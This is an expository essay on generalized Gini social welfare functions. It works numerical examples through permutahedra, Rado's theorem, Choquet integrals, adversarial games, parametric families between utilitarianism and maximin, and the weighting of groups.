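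If the weights rise at even one point in the ranking from worst-off to best-off, the rank-weighted sum can exceed the lowest sum over all assignments, and a transfer to someone worse off can reduce it. For example, the median of three people's utilities is a rank-weighted sum with weights 0, 1 and 0. The vector (0, 4, 8) has a median of 4, but assigning the whole weight to the worst-off person gives the lowest sum, 0. Moving one unit of utility from the middle person to the worst-off gives (1, 3, 8) and lowers the median to 3. Taking the worst assignment of the weights 0, 1 and 0 gives maximin, because minimizing the sum puts the weights in falling order, whatever order they started in.

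### The shape of the weight set

Postnikov (2005), in *Permutohedra, Associahedra, and Beyond*, studies the geometry of such assignments. Each assignment is a point whose coordinates are the weights of the first person, the second person and so on, and the permutahedron is the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. Because the weights always sum to 1, the shape has one dimension fewer than the number of people. With three people and three different weights, the six assignments are the corners of a hexagon. With four people and four different weights, the 24 assignments are the corners of a solid with eight hexagonal and six square faces. Two corners share an edge when their assignments differ by one swap of neighbouring weights, so the seven rows of the swapping table above trace a path along six edges.

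If some weights are equal, the shape has fewer corners. For three people, the maximin weights 1, 0 and 0 give a triangle, and the equal weights of the utilitarian rule give a single point.

The points between the corners are mixtures of assignments. An equal mixture of (7, 5, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 1, 3), again in sixteenths, is (6, 6, 2, 2). In A the two assignments give 4.5 and 5.5, and the mixture gives 5. A mixture's sum is an average of the sums at the corners, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Allowing mixtures therefore adds infinitely many weight vectors to the set but leaves the worst case unchanged.

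Richard Rado published a theorem in 1952 that identifies these vectors. In Postnikov's version, a vector belongs to the permutahedron if its entries have the same total as the original weights and no group of k people holds more than the k largest original weights combined. The vector (6, 6, 2, 2) belongs because 6 ≤ 7, 6 + 6 ≤ 7 + 5, and 6 + 6 + 2 ≤ 7 + 5 + 3. The vector (8, 4, 3, 1) does not, because its first entry is greater than 7. Neither does (7, 6, 2, 1), because its two largest entries sum to 13 and the limit is 12.

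*Quantum Sign Permutation Polytopes* (2010) restates the theorem in terms of majorization, a standard way to compare the inequality of two lists with the same total. One list majorizes another if, for every k, its k largest entries sum to at least as much as the other's k largest. Equivalently, lossless transfers from larger to smaller entries can turn the first list into the second, up to reordering. The permutahedron thus contains exactly the weight vectors that are at most as unequal as the original in this sense.

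Equal weights always belong to the set, so a generalized Gini score can never exceed the mean. Rado's theorem can also be used to compare two lists of weights. The reverse-rank weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 pass the test against the ordinary Gini weights, so their permutahedron lies inside the ordinary Gini permutahedron. The worst case over a smaller set cannot be lower, so the reverse-rank weights give every distribution at least as high a score as the ordinary Gini weights do.

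### Minimum weights for groups

Rado's upper limits on the weight a group may hold also set lower limits for everyone else. With the ordinary Gini weights for four people, any three hold at most 15/16, so the fourth holds at least 1/16. Similarly, any two people hold at least 4/16 and any three at least 9/16. In general, a group of k people holds at least the sum of the k smallest weights.

A function that assigns a number to every group in this way is a set function. Here the number depends only on the group's size. For the ordinary Gini weights it is the square of the group's share of the population, since (1/4)² = 1/16, (2/4)² = 4/16 and (3/4)² = 9/16. Gajdos writes other generalized Gini functions in the same form, with a different curve in place of the square.

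We can also use these minimum weights to compute welfare by dividing the utilities in A into layers and valuing each layer by the minimum weight of the group that reaches it.

| Layer of utility | Height | People who reach it | Minimum weight of that group | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 9/16 | 2.25 |
| 5 to 9 | 4 | 2 | 4/16 | 1 |
| 9 to 13 | 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 0.25 |
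| Sum | | | | 4.5 |

This sum is a Choquet integral. If each group were weighted by its share of the population (3/4 instead of 9/16, and so on), the sum would be the mean, 7. If a layer counted only when everyone reached it, the sum would be 1, the maximin score. The ordinary Gini lies between them because a benefit that only some people enjoy counts for less than their share but more than zero.

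Any weighted sum can be computed layer by layer, multiplying each layer's height by the total weight of the people who reach it. The sum is lowest when each of these totals is as small as possible. The sorted assignment minimizes all of them at once, giving the best-off person 1/16, the top two 4/16 together and the top three 9/16. The layers therefore reproduce the worst case, which proves the identity a second time without any swapping.

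Game theorists call the set of weight vectors that give every group at least its minimum the core of the set function. By Rado's theorem, the core here is the permutahedron, so W is the minimum of the weighted sum over the core. This holds because the set function is convex, meaning that a person adds at least as much to a large group's minimum as to a small group's. In the example, the successive members of a group add 1, 3, 5 and 7 sixteenths. These are the Gini weights from the best-off person to the worst-off, so the set function is convex exactly when the weights never rise with rank.

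The median cannot be the minimum over its core, because its core is empty. With three people, the median gives the ranked utilities weights 0, 1 and 0. A weight vector in the core must then give each person at least 0 and any two people at least 1 in total. Since the weights sum to 1, the third person must get 0. This applies to every pair, so all three weights would have to be 0, and they could not sum to 1.

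Gajdos connects the formula with the economist Menahem Yaari's theory of choice under risk, in which people distort probabilities instead of utilities. If the distortion squares each probability, a 1 in 4 chance of reaching the top layer counts as 1/16. One might therefore treat a distribution of utilities as a lottery over whose life one will lead, an idea from arguments about the veil of ignorance.

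### A planner against an adversary

Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, turns the identity into a game. A planner, whom Cousins calls the Dæmon, creates a world. An adversary, the Angel, sees the world and chooses which inhabitant the planner will become. The planner's payoff is that inhabitant's utility, and the adversary's payoff is its negative. The adversary therefore picks the worst-off inhabitant, so the planner does best to maximize the lowest utility, which is maximin. Cousins offers the game as a model of Rawls's original position, but whether real choosers should expect such an adversary is a separate, moral question.

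Cousins then limits the adversary's power. Instead of picking a person, the adversary picks a weight vector from a permitted weight set, and the planner receives the weighted sum of utilities. This is the expected utility of someone who becomes each inhabitant with a probability equal to that inhabitant's weight. Theorem 4.2 of the paper matches four weight sets with four familiar rules. Applied to the three policies, they give:

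| What the adversary may choose | Resulting rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weights that sum to 1 | Maximin | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Only equal weights | Utilitarian | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Any weights of at least 1/8 per person | Half utilitarian, half maximin | 4 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 in any order | Ordinary Gini | 4.5 | 4.625 | 4 |

In the second case the adversary has no choice. If the fixed weights are unequal, the result is a weighted utilitarian sum that favours particular people. Cousins finds the third case surprising, but a short calculation explains it. Each of the four people must get a weight of at least 1/8, which uses half the total weight, and the adversary gives the other half to the worst-off person. The weights are then 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, so this rule is a generalized Gini function when the minimums are equal.

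Cousins interprets the fourth case as a utilitarian calculation under uncertainty. Suppose that A lists the average utilities of four regions, and that the planner knows the regions hold 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 of the population, but not which region has which share. The population's mean utility could then be any of the 24 sums in the table, and W is the highest level that the planner can guarantee. This interpretation does not work for four individuals, because a utilitarian already knows that each person's weight should be 1/4. The unequal weights then need a different defence, which Cousins accepts that fairness can supply. Cousins also notes that the Gini rules follow from fairness axioms that do not involve uncertainty.

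The adversary sees the planner's choice before assigning the weights, so it gains nothing by choosing the assignment by lottery, because a mixture of assignments can't give a lower score than the worst of them. Randomising can help the planner, however. Suppose the only options are (2, 8) and (8, 2), and the adversary must hand out weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Whichever option the planner picks, the score is 3.5. If the planner may toss a coin, and the adversary must assign the weights before it lands, each person expects 5 and the score is 5. Cousins proves that when both sides may randomise in this way, the score is the same whoever moves first. In this example, an adversary who had to move first would average the two assignments into equal weights, and the planner would again get 5.

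The gap between 3.5 and 5 shows that a score depends on whether one applies it before or after a lottery. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* applies it before, to expected utilities. When there are too few resources for everyone, people who miss out in a given round have zero utility, which makes scores after the draw uninformative. Expected utilities match people's long-run averages if the allocation is repeated many times. Siddique and colleagues also point out that a policy that randomises can be fairer than any that doesn't. The argument from long-run averages is weaker if the planner tosses the coin only once, because someone then ends up with 2 permanently.

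The adversary's best response stays the same if the planner's payoff is an increasing function of utility, such as the logarithm, because the function doesn't change how people rank. Cousins uses this to build rules that both sort people and apply a concave function. With logarithms and the ordinary Gini weights, and the result converted back so that an equal distribution of 4 scores 4, A scores 2.93, B 4.35 and C 4. These rules address the complaint that rank weights alone don't account for starting levels, but they are harder to justify from first principles. Cousins reports that nobody has found axioms that single them out, and that combining the axioms for Gini functions with those for averages of powers or logarithms leaves only the utilitarian rule and maximin.

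### What the rule reveals about the weight set

Theorem 4.2 also has a converse. If the worst case over some weight set equals a given generalized Gini function for every utility vector, then the smallest convex set containing those weights must be the permutahedron of the Gini weights. The weight set can therefore be any subset of the permutahedron that includes all its corners.

Suppose first that the weight set contained a vector outside the permutahedron, such as (8, 4, 3, 1) in sixteenths. By Rado's theorem, this vector gives some group more total weight than any assignment of the original weights could. Here the first person has 8/16, but the limit for one person is 7/16. Let that group have utility 0 and everyone else utility 1. In this example the utilities are (0, 1, 1, 1), and the extra vector gives a weighted sum of 8/16. This is below the Gini score of 9/16, so the minimum over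 the weight set no longer equals the Gini score.

Now suppose that one of the corners were missing. Choose a utility vector with four different utilities for which the missing assignment is the sorted one. No other vector in the permutahedron gives a sum as low, so the worst case over the remaining set would be too high. (This step assumes that the weight set contains its own boundary points.)

The converse is a case of a general theorem about convex sets. *Foundation of one-particle reduced density matrix functional theory for excited states* (2021), a paper on quantum physics, states that a closed and bounded convex set is completely determined by the extreme values that linear functions take on it. The paper relies on this theorem because it uses a close relative of the Gini identity. If a quantum system can be in several states with fixed weights, the lowest possible average energy comes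 from putting the largest weight on the lowest energy level, the second largest on the next, and so on.

A worst case over assignments is the same as maximin exactly when the adversary can place the whole weight on any single person. An adversary who can only rearrange the ordinary Gini weights places at most 7/16 on anyone and at least 1/16 on the best-off. For the vector (0, 1, 1, 1), an adversary who can place the whole weight on one person brings the score down to 0, while one who can only rearrange a list whose largest weight is w₁ brings it down to 1 − w₁. These scores are equal only if w₁ is 1 and all the other weights are 0.

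In the Gini identity, the adversary chooses only who holds which weight, and the list of weights stays fixed. If the list consists of four equal weights, rearranging them changes nothing and the result is the utilitarian rule. Averaging over the assignments instead of taking the worst gives the mean utility for every list, however unequal. The degree of priority for the worse-off thus depends on how unequal the weights are. Because the adversary already picks the worst assignment, moving from Gini welfare towards maximin requires a larger set of allowed weight vectors.

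## From equal weights to maximin

More unequal weights give the adversary a larger set of weights to choose from, so no distribution can score higher under them. If the ordinary Gini weights for four people change from 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 to 8/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 0, A falls from 4.5 to 3.75 and B from 4.625 to 4.375, while C stays at 4.

Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) give maximin. Many paths connect these two ends, and they differ in the weight they give to the people in the middle.

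### The single-parameter family

The best-known path comes from Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*. One number, δ (delta), which is at least 1, fixes all the weights. Among n people, the weight at position i from the bottom is

wᵢ = ((n − i + 1)^δ − (n − i)^δ) / n^δ.

For four people and δ = 3, the cubes of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 64, 27, 8, 1 and 0. The differences between neighbours are 37, 19, 7 and 1, so the weights are 37/64, 19/64, 7/64 and 1/64. The weights sum to 1 for any δ because the differences add up to n^δ, which is also the divisor.

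| δ | Weights, worst-off to best-off | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 (÷ 4) | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 7, 5, 3, 1 (÷ 16) | 4.5 | 4.625 | 4 | B |
| 3 | 37, 19, 7, 1 (÷ 64) | 3.25 | 4.09 | 4 | B |
| 4 | 175, 65, 15, 1 (÷ 256) | 2.53 | 3.76 | 4 | C |
| 10 | 0.944, 0.055, 0.001, 0.000 | 1.23 | 3.11 | 4 | C |

When δ is a whole number, the score is the expected utility of the worst-off person among δ random draws with replacement. The lowest draw is at position i or higher when every draw is, which has probability ((n − i + 1)/n)^δ. Subtracting the corresponding probability for position i + 1 gives the weight wᵢ. With three draws from A, the chance of missing the worst-off person every time is 27/64, so the lowest utility drawn is 1 with probability 37/64. *Unbiased estimation in new Gini index extensions under gamma distributions* (Vila and Saulo, 2025) gives the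 corresponding formula for a continuous distribution.

Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, read the draws as a kind of altruism. Each person meets δ − 1 others at random, and if any of them is worse off, the person's own well-being drops to the lowest utility among them. The score is the average of everyone's resulting well-being. A higher δ means that each person meets more people.

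Nothing requires δ to be a whole number. The layers used for the Choquet integral still work, except that each layer's height now counts in proportion to the share of people who reach it raised to the power δ:

- W(A) = 1 + 4(3/4)^δ + 4(1/2)^δ + 4(1/4)^δ
- W(B) = 3 + 2(3/4)^δ + 2(1/2)^δ

The shares are below 1, so their powers shrink as δ rises, and each score falls towards its first term, the lowest utility. Equating the scores shows that A is best until δ reaches about 1.88, B from there to about 3.24, and C beyond that. The same powers give the smallest total weight that the adversary can give a group. Since these minimums fall as δ rises, the weight set for a higher δ always contains the set for a lower δ.

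Many formulas take the weights from equal to (1, 0, …, 0), but two requirements single out this one. First, the proportions between the weights, counted from the best-off person, must stay the same as the group grows, so a fifth person at the bottom adds 9 to the series 1, 3, 5, 7. Second, duplicating the whole group must leave its score unchanged. Araar and Duclos credit Donaldson and Weymark with proving that only differences of powers satisfy both. The reverse-rank weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 meet the first requirement but fail the second, since they give A a score of 5 and two copies of A a score of 4.78.

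Authors number the family differently, so interpreting a published parameter requires knowing which convention it follows. Many set the parameter to 1 for the ordinary Gini, so their value is δ − 1. Tibiletti and Subramanian (2014), in *Inequality aversion and the extended Gini*, also use slightly different weights, the reverse ranks raised to a power. With an exponent of 2, four people get weights in the proportions 16, 9, 4 and 1, which fall between the lists for δ = 2 and δ = 3 above.

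Tibiletti and Subramanian also show what changes when δ rises above 2, using the distribution (10, 20, 30, 40, 50). Moving 5 from the richest person to the second-richest gives (10, 20, 30, 45, 45), and moving 5 from the third-poorest to the second-poorest gives (10, 25, 25, 40, 50). With δ = 2, both transfers raise the score from 22 to 22.4. With δ = 3, the transfer near the top adds 0.24 and the one near the bottom adds 0.72.

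When δ is between 1 and 2, the pattern reverses. At δ = 1.5 the transfer at the top adds 0.37 and the one lower down only 0.20. Someone who wants a mild version of the ordinary Gini might choose such a value without noticing that it favours transfers among the well-off over equal transfers between neighbours near the bottom.

### How far ordinary Gini is from maximin

Among four people the two rules look fairly close, since the worst-off person already has 7/16 of the ordinary Gini weight, but they are much further apart in a large population. Greselin, Pellegrino and Vernizzi (2020), in *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index*, write the ordinary Gini weight as 2(1 − p), where p is the share of people who are poorer and the average weight is 1. The poorest person thus gets twice the average weight, and someone in the middle gets the average. For the whole family, the weight is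 δ(1 − p)^(δ−1), so even the poorest person gets only δ times the average. The poorest share p of the population together carries 1 − (1 − p)^δ of the total weight.

| δ | Poorest 1% | Poorest 10% | Poorest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 69 | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Under ordinary Gini the poorest 1 per cent carry less than 2 per cent of the weight, and δ must reach about 69 before they carry half. If 1 per cent of a population has a utility of 0 and everyone else has 10, the mean is 9.9, ordinary Gini welfare is 9.8, the score with δ = 69 is about 5 and the maximin score is 0. *Revisiting "A universal model for the Lorenz curve with novel applications"* (2026) gives the general formula for the Gini index in this two-group case. It also notes that as the parameter goes to infinity, the index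 depends only on the minimum income, which it identifies with Rawls's criterion.

That limit holds for a population of fixed size. If δ is fixed and the population n grows, the weight on the single worst-off person is roughly δ/n, which approaches zero. In a country of a million people, δ would have to be about 693,000 for the worst-off person to get half the total weight. Calling a δ of 5 or 10 "nearly Rawlsian" is therefore misleading unless one says how many people there are, or how large a group at the bottom one has in mind.

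### Mixing the mean and the minimum

A more direct compromise between the two rules is to average their scores:

W = (1 − r) × mean + r × minimum,

where r runs from 0 for the utilitarian rule to 1 for maximin. Bossert and Kamaga (2018), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, and Schneider and Kim (2020), in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*, both derive this mixture from axioms. The weights are (1 − r)/n for everyone and an extra r for the worst-off.

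As in the half-and-half case of Cousins's game, the mixture's weight set contains every weighting that gives each person at least (1 − r)/n. For four people, this set is a tetrahedron, a smaller copy of the maximin set, with four corners rather than the 24 that unequal weights can produce. A scores 7 − 6r, B scores 5.5 − 2.5r and C scores 4, so A is best when r is below 3/7, B is best between 3/7 and 0.6, and C is best above 0.6. The best option changes in the same order in the single-parameter family, but the two paths otherwise differ.

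With r = 1/2, A scores 4 and B 4.25, both lower than under ordinary Gini. But (1, 1, 1, 5) scores 1.5 under the mixture and 1.25 under ordinary Gini. So neither rule is more averse to inequality than the other, and neither weight set contains the other. The mixture puts more weight on how far the worst-off person is below the mean, whereas ordinary Gini also penalizes the gap between the best-off person and the two in the middle.

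Inequality among people above the bottom does not affect the mixture's score. Changing A to (1, 7, 7, 13) leaves the score the same for every r, while ordinary Gini welfare rises from 4.5 to 4.75. The mixture also gives the worst-off person a weight of at least r, however large the population. If a million people have 10 and one has 0, the mixture with r = 1/2 scores about 5, and ordinary Gini scores almost 10. Anyone who thinks one very bad life should weigh heavily in a large society has a reason to prefer the mixture. But a mistake in one person's data can halve the score.

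Another rule caps the weight the adversary may put on any one person, instead of guaranteeing everyone a minimum weight. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, rank policies by the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α of the population. For n people, this corresponds to a cap of 1/(αn) on each weight. The adversary gives the full cap to the worst-off person, then to the next worst-off, and so on until the weight runs out. With four people and α = 1/2, the cap is 1/2, so A scores 3 and B and C both score 4. The rule is utilitarian at α = 1 and approaches maximin as α falls towards 0.

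Fan and colleagues compared this rule with ordinary Gini in a simulated population of a million, where a policy decided who would receive a treatment. The policy best for the mean produced the widest spread of results. The policy best for ordinary Gini narrowed the spread, and the policy best for the poorest tenth narrowed it most. In data from an American job-training experiment, policies chosen for the mean or for the bottom 80 per cent could impose substantial losses on the bottom quarter, while policies chosen for the bottom 25 or 30 per cent did reasonably well by a range of standards. At least in that programme, focusing on a small group at the bottom harmed everyone else less than one might fear.

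### Power means

Gini weights depend on people's ranks. Power means, which underlie Atkinson's measures of inequality, instead depend on the size of each utility. Raise every utility to a power p, take the average, and then take the p-th root:

Mₚ = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the utilities. As p falls towards minus infinity, low utilities have more influence on the average, which approaches the lowest utility. The utilities must be positive.

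| p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0 | 4.92 | 5.21 | 4 |
| −1 | 2.88 | 4.88 | 4 |
| −5 | 1.32 | 3.88 | 4 |
| minus infinity | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The best option again goes from A to B to C, switching at p ≈ 0.14 and p ≈ −4.29. No power mean between the endpoints is also a generalized Gini function. In C everyone has 4, and a tiny gain to one person raises any power mean with finite p by a quarter of the gain, because the function is smooth there and treats the four people alike. The same gain raises a Gini function by the gain times the weight on the best-off position. The two can agree only if that weight is 1/4. Since it is the smallest of four weights that sum to 1, all four must then be 1/4, which is the utilitarian rule. The only other case is p equal to minus infinity, which is maximin. The argument works for any number of people, and it fits Cousins's finding that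 only the endpoints satisfy the axioms for both families.

The choice between the families matters most when one person is extremely badly off. For negative p, the power mean is at most n^(1/|p|) times the lowest utility. In a population of a million with p = −10, the score can't exceed about four times the worst-off person's utility, however much the others have. That person's utility would barely affect a Gini function with δ = 10. Power means are therefore much closer to maximin in large populations, provided that zero on the utility scale is meaningful.

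That proviso is important because adding a constant to everyone's utility can change a power mean's ranking. The geometric mean ranks B above A. Adding 10 to every utility gives (11, 15, 19, 23) for A and (13, 15, 17, 17) for B, and the geometric mean then ranks A first, with 16.4 against 15.4. Gini rankings don't change when everyone gains the same constant, or when all utilities double. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* also covers a family named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, which averages exponentials instead of powers. Kolm's rankings don't change when everyone gains the same constant, but they can change when all utilities double.

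Araar and Duclos combine the two approaches by transforming incomes with a power function or logarithm and then applying the single-parameter weights, so that one parameter controls aversion to unequal levels and the other aversion to unequal ranks. They prove that, among rank-weighted sums of transformed incomes whose weights don't depend on population size, only this family satisfies the duplication requirement and yields an inequality index that respects transfers and doesn't change when all incomes grow in proportion. This partly justifies rules of the kind Cousins proposed, but the proof assumes the rank-weighted sum.

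### Reaching leximin

The scores in these families approach the lowest utility, but the rankings approach leximin rather than maximin. For any finite δ, (4, 4, 4, 9) scores higher than (4, 4, 4, 4), by 5/4^δ. This difference shrinks towards zero as δ grows but stays positive, whereas maximin ranks the two distributions equally.

A generalized Gini function can rank any finite list of outcomes exactly as leximin does if its weights fall steeply enough. Suppose the weights are proportional to 1, ε, ε², and so on, and each outcome's utilities are sorted from worst-off to best-off. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference between two outcomes at the same position, and D the largest. Then any positive ε up to d/(d + D) works.

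To see why, suppose leximin prefers x to y, and let k be the first position where they differ. Before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, x gains at least d × ε^(k−1) over y at position k. In all later positions together it can lose at most D × (ε^k + ε^(k+1) + …), which is less than D × ε^k/(1 − ε). The gain is at least this large when d ≥ Dε/(1 − ε), or equivalently ε ≤ d/(d + D), so x scores higher.

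For A, B and C the smallest difference is 1 and the largest is 9, so ε = 1/10 is small enough. The weights are then 1000, 100, 10 and 1, divided by 1111. A scores 1.44, B 3.22 and C 4, which matches leximin's order. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a ratio of 1/3 also works here. On a survey scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, a ratio of 1/11 reproduces leximin for every possible set of answers, because the number of possible sets is also finite. With more than about sixteen people, the smallest weights are rounded away in ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits.

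No fixed list of weights reproduces leximin for all vectors. If the best-off position has a weight of zero, the rule ranks (4, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 9) equally. If it has a positive weight, a large enough gain at the top can outweigh any loss below. With the weights just used, (3, 3, 3, 1115) scores slightly higher than C, although leximin ranks C higher.

No other scoring formula reproduces leximin for all vectors either. Suppose one did, for two people. For every number t, it would have to score (t, t + 2) above (t, t + 1), and the gap between the two scores would contain a fraction. The gaps for different values of t can't overlap, because leximin ranks every vector with a higher minimum above every vector with a lower one. Each number t would therefore have a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

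The difficulty also arises outside welfare economics, for instance in ranking solutions by how well they meet a collection of flexible constraints, the setting of *On the analytic representation of the Leximin ordering* (1997). For utilities between 0 and 1, *Leximin optimality and fuzzy set-theoretic operations* (2001) proves that one can still obtain a leximin-best solution as the limit of the best solutions under rank-based weights or under power means.

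Suppose a planner can choose any s from 0 to 1, which gives the worse-off person utility 2s − s² and the better-off person 3 − s. Under leximin, the planner chooses s = 1. Under a Gini function with weight w₁ on the worse-off person and w₂ on the better-off person, the planner chooses s = 1 − w₂/(2w₁). That is 5/6 for the ordinary Gini weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and 17/18 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the better-off person has any weight, the planner stops short of 1, because near 1 raising s further takes far more utility from the better-off person than it gives to the worse-off person.

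## Weighting groups instead of individuals

So far each entry in a utility vector has stood for one person. Planners often have only averages for regions, age bands or income classes, and they can use those averages as entries in the same formula. The score then depends on how the groups are defined.

Suppose that 90 people each have a utility of 10 and 10 people each have 4. Treated as two groups, they form the vector (4, 10). The ordinary Gini weights for two entries are 3/4 and 1/4, so the score is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. The same rule applied to all 100 individuals gives 8.86, because the ten worst-off people receive 19 per cent of the weight.

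The two-group calculation gives three quarters of the weight to a tenth of the people, so each member of the small group has 27 times the weight of each member of the large one. With a hundred separate entries, the ratio averages about 2.

Weighting groups instead of individuals can change a decision. A reform that raises the ten people from 4 to 6 and lowers the ninety from 10 to 9 increases the group score from 5.5 to 6.75 but reduces the individual score from 8.86 to 8.43. The ninety lose 90 units in total, while the ten gain only 20.

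Redrawing the boundaries also changes the score, even though nobody's utility changes.

| Division of the hundred people | Group averages | Ordinary Gini score |
|---|---|---|
| The ten, the ninety | 4, 10 | 5.5 |
| The ten, two halves of the ninety | 4, 10, 10 | 6.67 |
| Two halves of the ten, the ninety | 4, 4, 10 | 4.67 |
| Ten groups of ten | 4, then nine entries of 10 | 8.86 |
| The ten as one group, the ninety as individuals | 4, then ninety entries of 10 | 9.87 |

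The last score is higher than the population's mean of 9.4. Equal groups of ten give the same score as individuals, but real regions and classes are rarely equal in size. Plain averaging has the same fault, because the mean of the group averages is 7 for two groups and 8 after the large group splits.

### A curve for population shares

The repair is to attach weights to shares of the population instead of to entries in a list. Cut the utilities into layers, as in the Choquet integral, and multiply the height of each layer by f(p), where p is the proportion of people who enjoy at least that level:

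W = sum over all layers of height × f(p).

The curve f starts at f(0) = 0, never falls and ends at f(1) = 1, so a benefit that everyone enjoys counts in full. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) calls f an importance function and defends it with an argument about choice under risk.

In the example, everyone has at least 4, and 90 per cent of people have 6 more. With the square function, f(p) = p², the score is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.9² = 8.86. Splitting the 90 per cent into two equal groups doesn't change the score, because 90 per cent of the population still reach 10.

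For individuals, the square function gives the ordinary Gini weights. A group's weight is f at the share of people at or above the group's level, minus f at the share above it. The ten people at 4 therefore get a combined weight of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Mosler counts from the bottom instead, using the curve's mirror image.

To favour the worse-off, the curve must be convex, rising more steeply as p grows. The single-parameter family uses powers of p, as *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings* (2011) sets out. Other rules in the Gini class use other curves.

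| Curve f(p) | Rule | Score for the hundred people |
|---|---|---|
| p | Utilitarian | 9.4 |
| p² | Ordinary Gini | 8.86 |
| p³ | Single-parameter family, δ = 3 | 8.37 |
| 0 up to p = 0.8, then a straight line to 1 | Average of the poorest fifth | 7 |
| 0 for every p below 1 | Maximin | 4 |

The method works for any number of unequal groups. In Buchak's example, 20 per cent of a society have a utility of 1, 50 per cent have 4, 29 per cent have 6 and 1 per cent have 7. The mean is 4.01, so a utilitarian narrowly prefers this society to one in which everyone has 4. The square function gives 1 + 3 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.3² + 1 × 0.01² ≈ 3.10, so the equal society ranks higher. A concave function favours the better-off, and the square root of p gives 4.88.

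### Replication and splitting

Under the replication principle, replacing each person with k people who have the same utility leaves an outcome exactly as good. Dalton stated the idea for income inequality. Any rule that uses one curve f for all population sizes satisfies the principle, because copying everyone leaves the share of people at each utility level unchanged.

The converse also holds. Suppose there is a generalized Gini rule for each population size, and together these rules satisfy replication. If the top k of n people have a utility of 1 and everyone else has 0, the score is the total weight on the top k positions. Replicating the population leaves the score unchanged, so the top 3 of 4 people must carry the same total weight as the top 6 of 8 or the top 75 of 100. The total therefore depends only on the share k/n, and the curve f gives the total for each share.

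The reverse-rank weights do not come from a single curve, and copying everyone can change which outcome ranks higher. A beats B with one or two copies of each person, ties with three and loses with four. The weights therefore fail even the weaker principle in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025), which requires that two outcomes for the same number of people keep their ranking when both populations grow by the same factor. Total utility satisfies the weaker principle but fails the stronger one, because doubling the population doubles the total.

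Trannoy and Weymark point out that the stronger principle assumes welfare is a per-person quantity and population size does not matter. An average ranks a large population of equally well-off people below a single person who is slightly better off than each of them. This problem does not arise when every option involves the same people.

Replication does not determine which convex curve to use. *Consistency, replication invariance, and generalized gini bargaining solutions* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) narrows the choice to powers of p for bargaining problems, by combining replication with conditions that relate solutions for groups of different sizes.

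Replication alone does not remove the dependence on group boundaries. If 900 people have 10 and 100 have 4, and they still count as two groups, the unweighted group score is still 5.5. In *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026) therefore add a separate axiom that splitting a group into two parts, each with the same income distribution as the whole, does not change social welfare. They study inequality of opportunity and group people with similar parental incomes. They prove from this axiom, replication and several others that each group must count in proportion to its size.

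Unlike a Gini rule, their rule averages exponentials, as Kolm's does, but over the expected utilities of groups. They also rewrite it as a worst case in which an adversary chooses the group weights, with a penalty for moving them away from the true population shares. If their parameter for aversion to unequal opportunity is 0.2, the adversary in the example raises the weight on the ten people from 0.10 to 0.27, and the score, including the penalty, is 8.96. The true shares therefore still affect the result, whereas the Gini adversary's list of weights does not depend on them.

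### When unequal groups should count equally

Wienand and colleagues cite two recent theories of equal opportunity that deliberately treat all groups as equal in size or weight. This isolates the question of how much priority the disadvantaged deserve, but makes the theories harder to apply to real populations.

Equal standing makes sense when the group has a claim of its own. A federation may promise each member state the same voice, and a drug regulator may require a medicine to work in every age band, including the smallest. The list of groups then needs a justification that doesn't depend on the scores, and the splitting axiom is no longer compelling, because half an age band has no separate claim. Equal standing is much harder to defend if a group's average only summarises how its members fare, because it makes each person's weight depend on how many others share their label.

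Another reason is the uncertainty that Cousins describes about which group has which of the known sizes. If the sizes are 90 and 10, the population's mean is either 9.4 or 4.6, so the planner is guaranteed only 4.6. The score of 5.5 is the guaranteed mean when the sizes are 75 and 25. If the planner learns that the sizes are 45, 45 and 10, and that two of the three groups average 10 and the other averages 4, the guaranteed mean rises to 7.3. In this case the score ought to depend on how the groups are drawn, because the finer division rules out the possibility that 90 per cent of people have 4.

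This reason no longer applies once the planner knows which group is which. Cousins notes that weighting groups by their population frequencies gives a uniform average over individuals, which is 9.4 here.

### What group averages hide

Averaging also removes differences within groups, and a curve for population shares cannot recover them. The four people in A = (1, 5, 9, 13) can be split into pairs in three ways.

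| Groups | Averages | Ordinary Gini | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four individuals | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 4.5 | 1 |
| {1, 5} and {9, 13} | 3, 11 | 5 | 3 |
| {1, 9} and {5, 13} | 5, 9 | 6 | 5 |
| {1, 13} and {5, 9} | 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |

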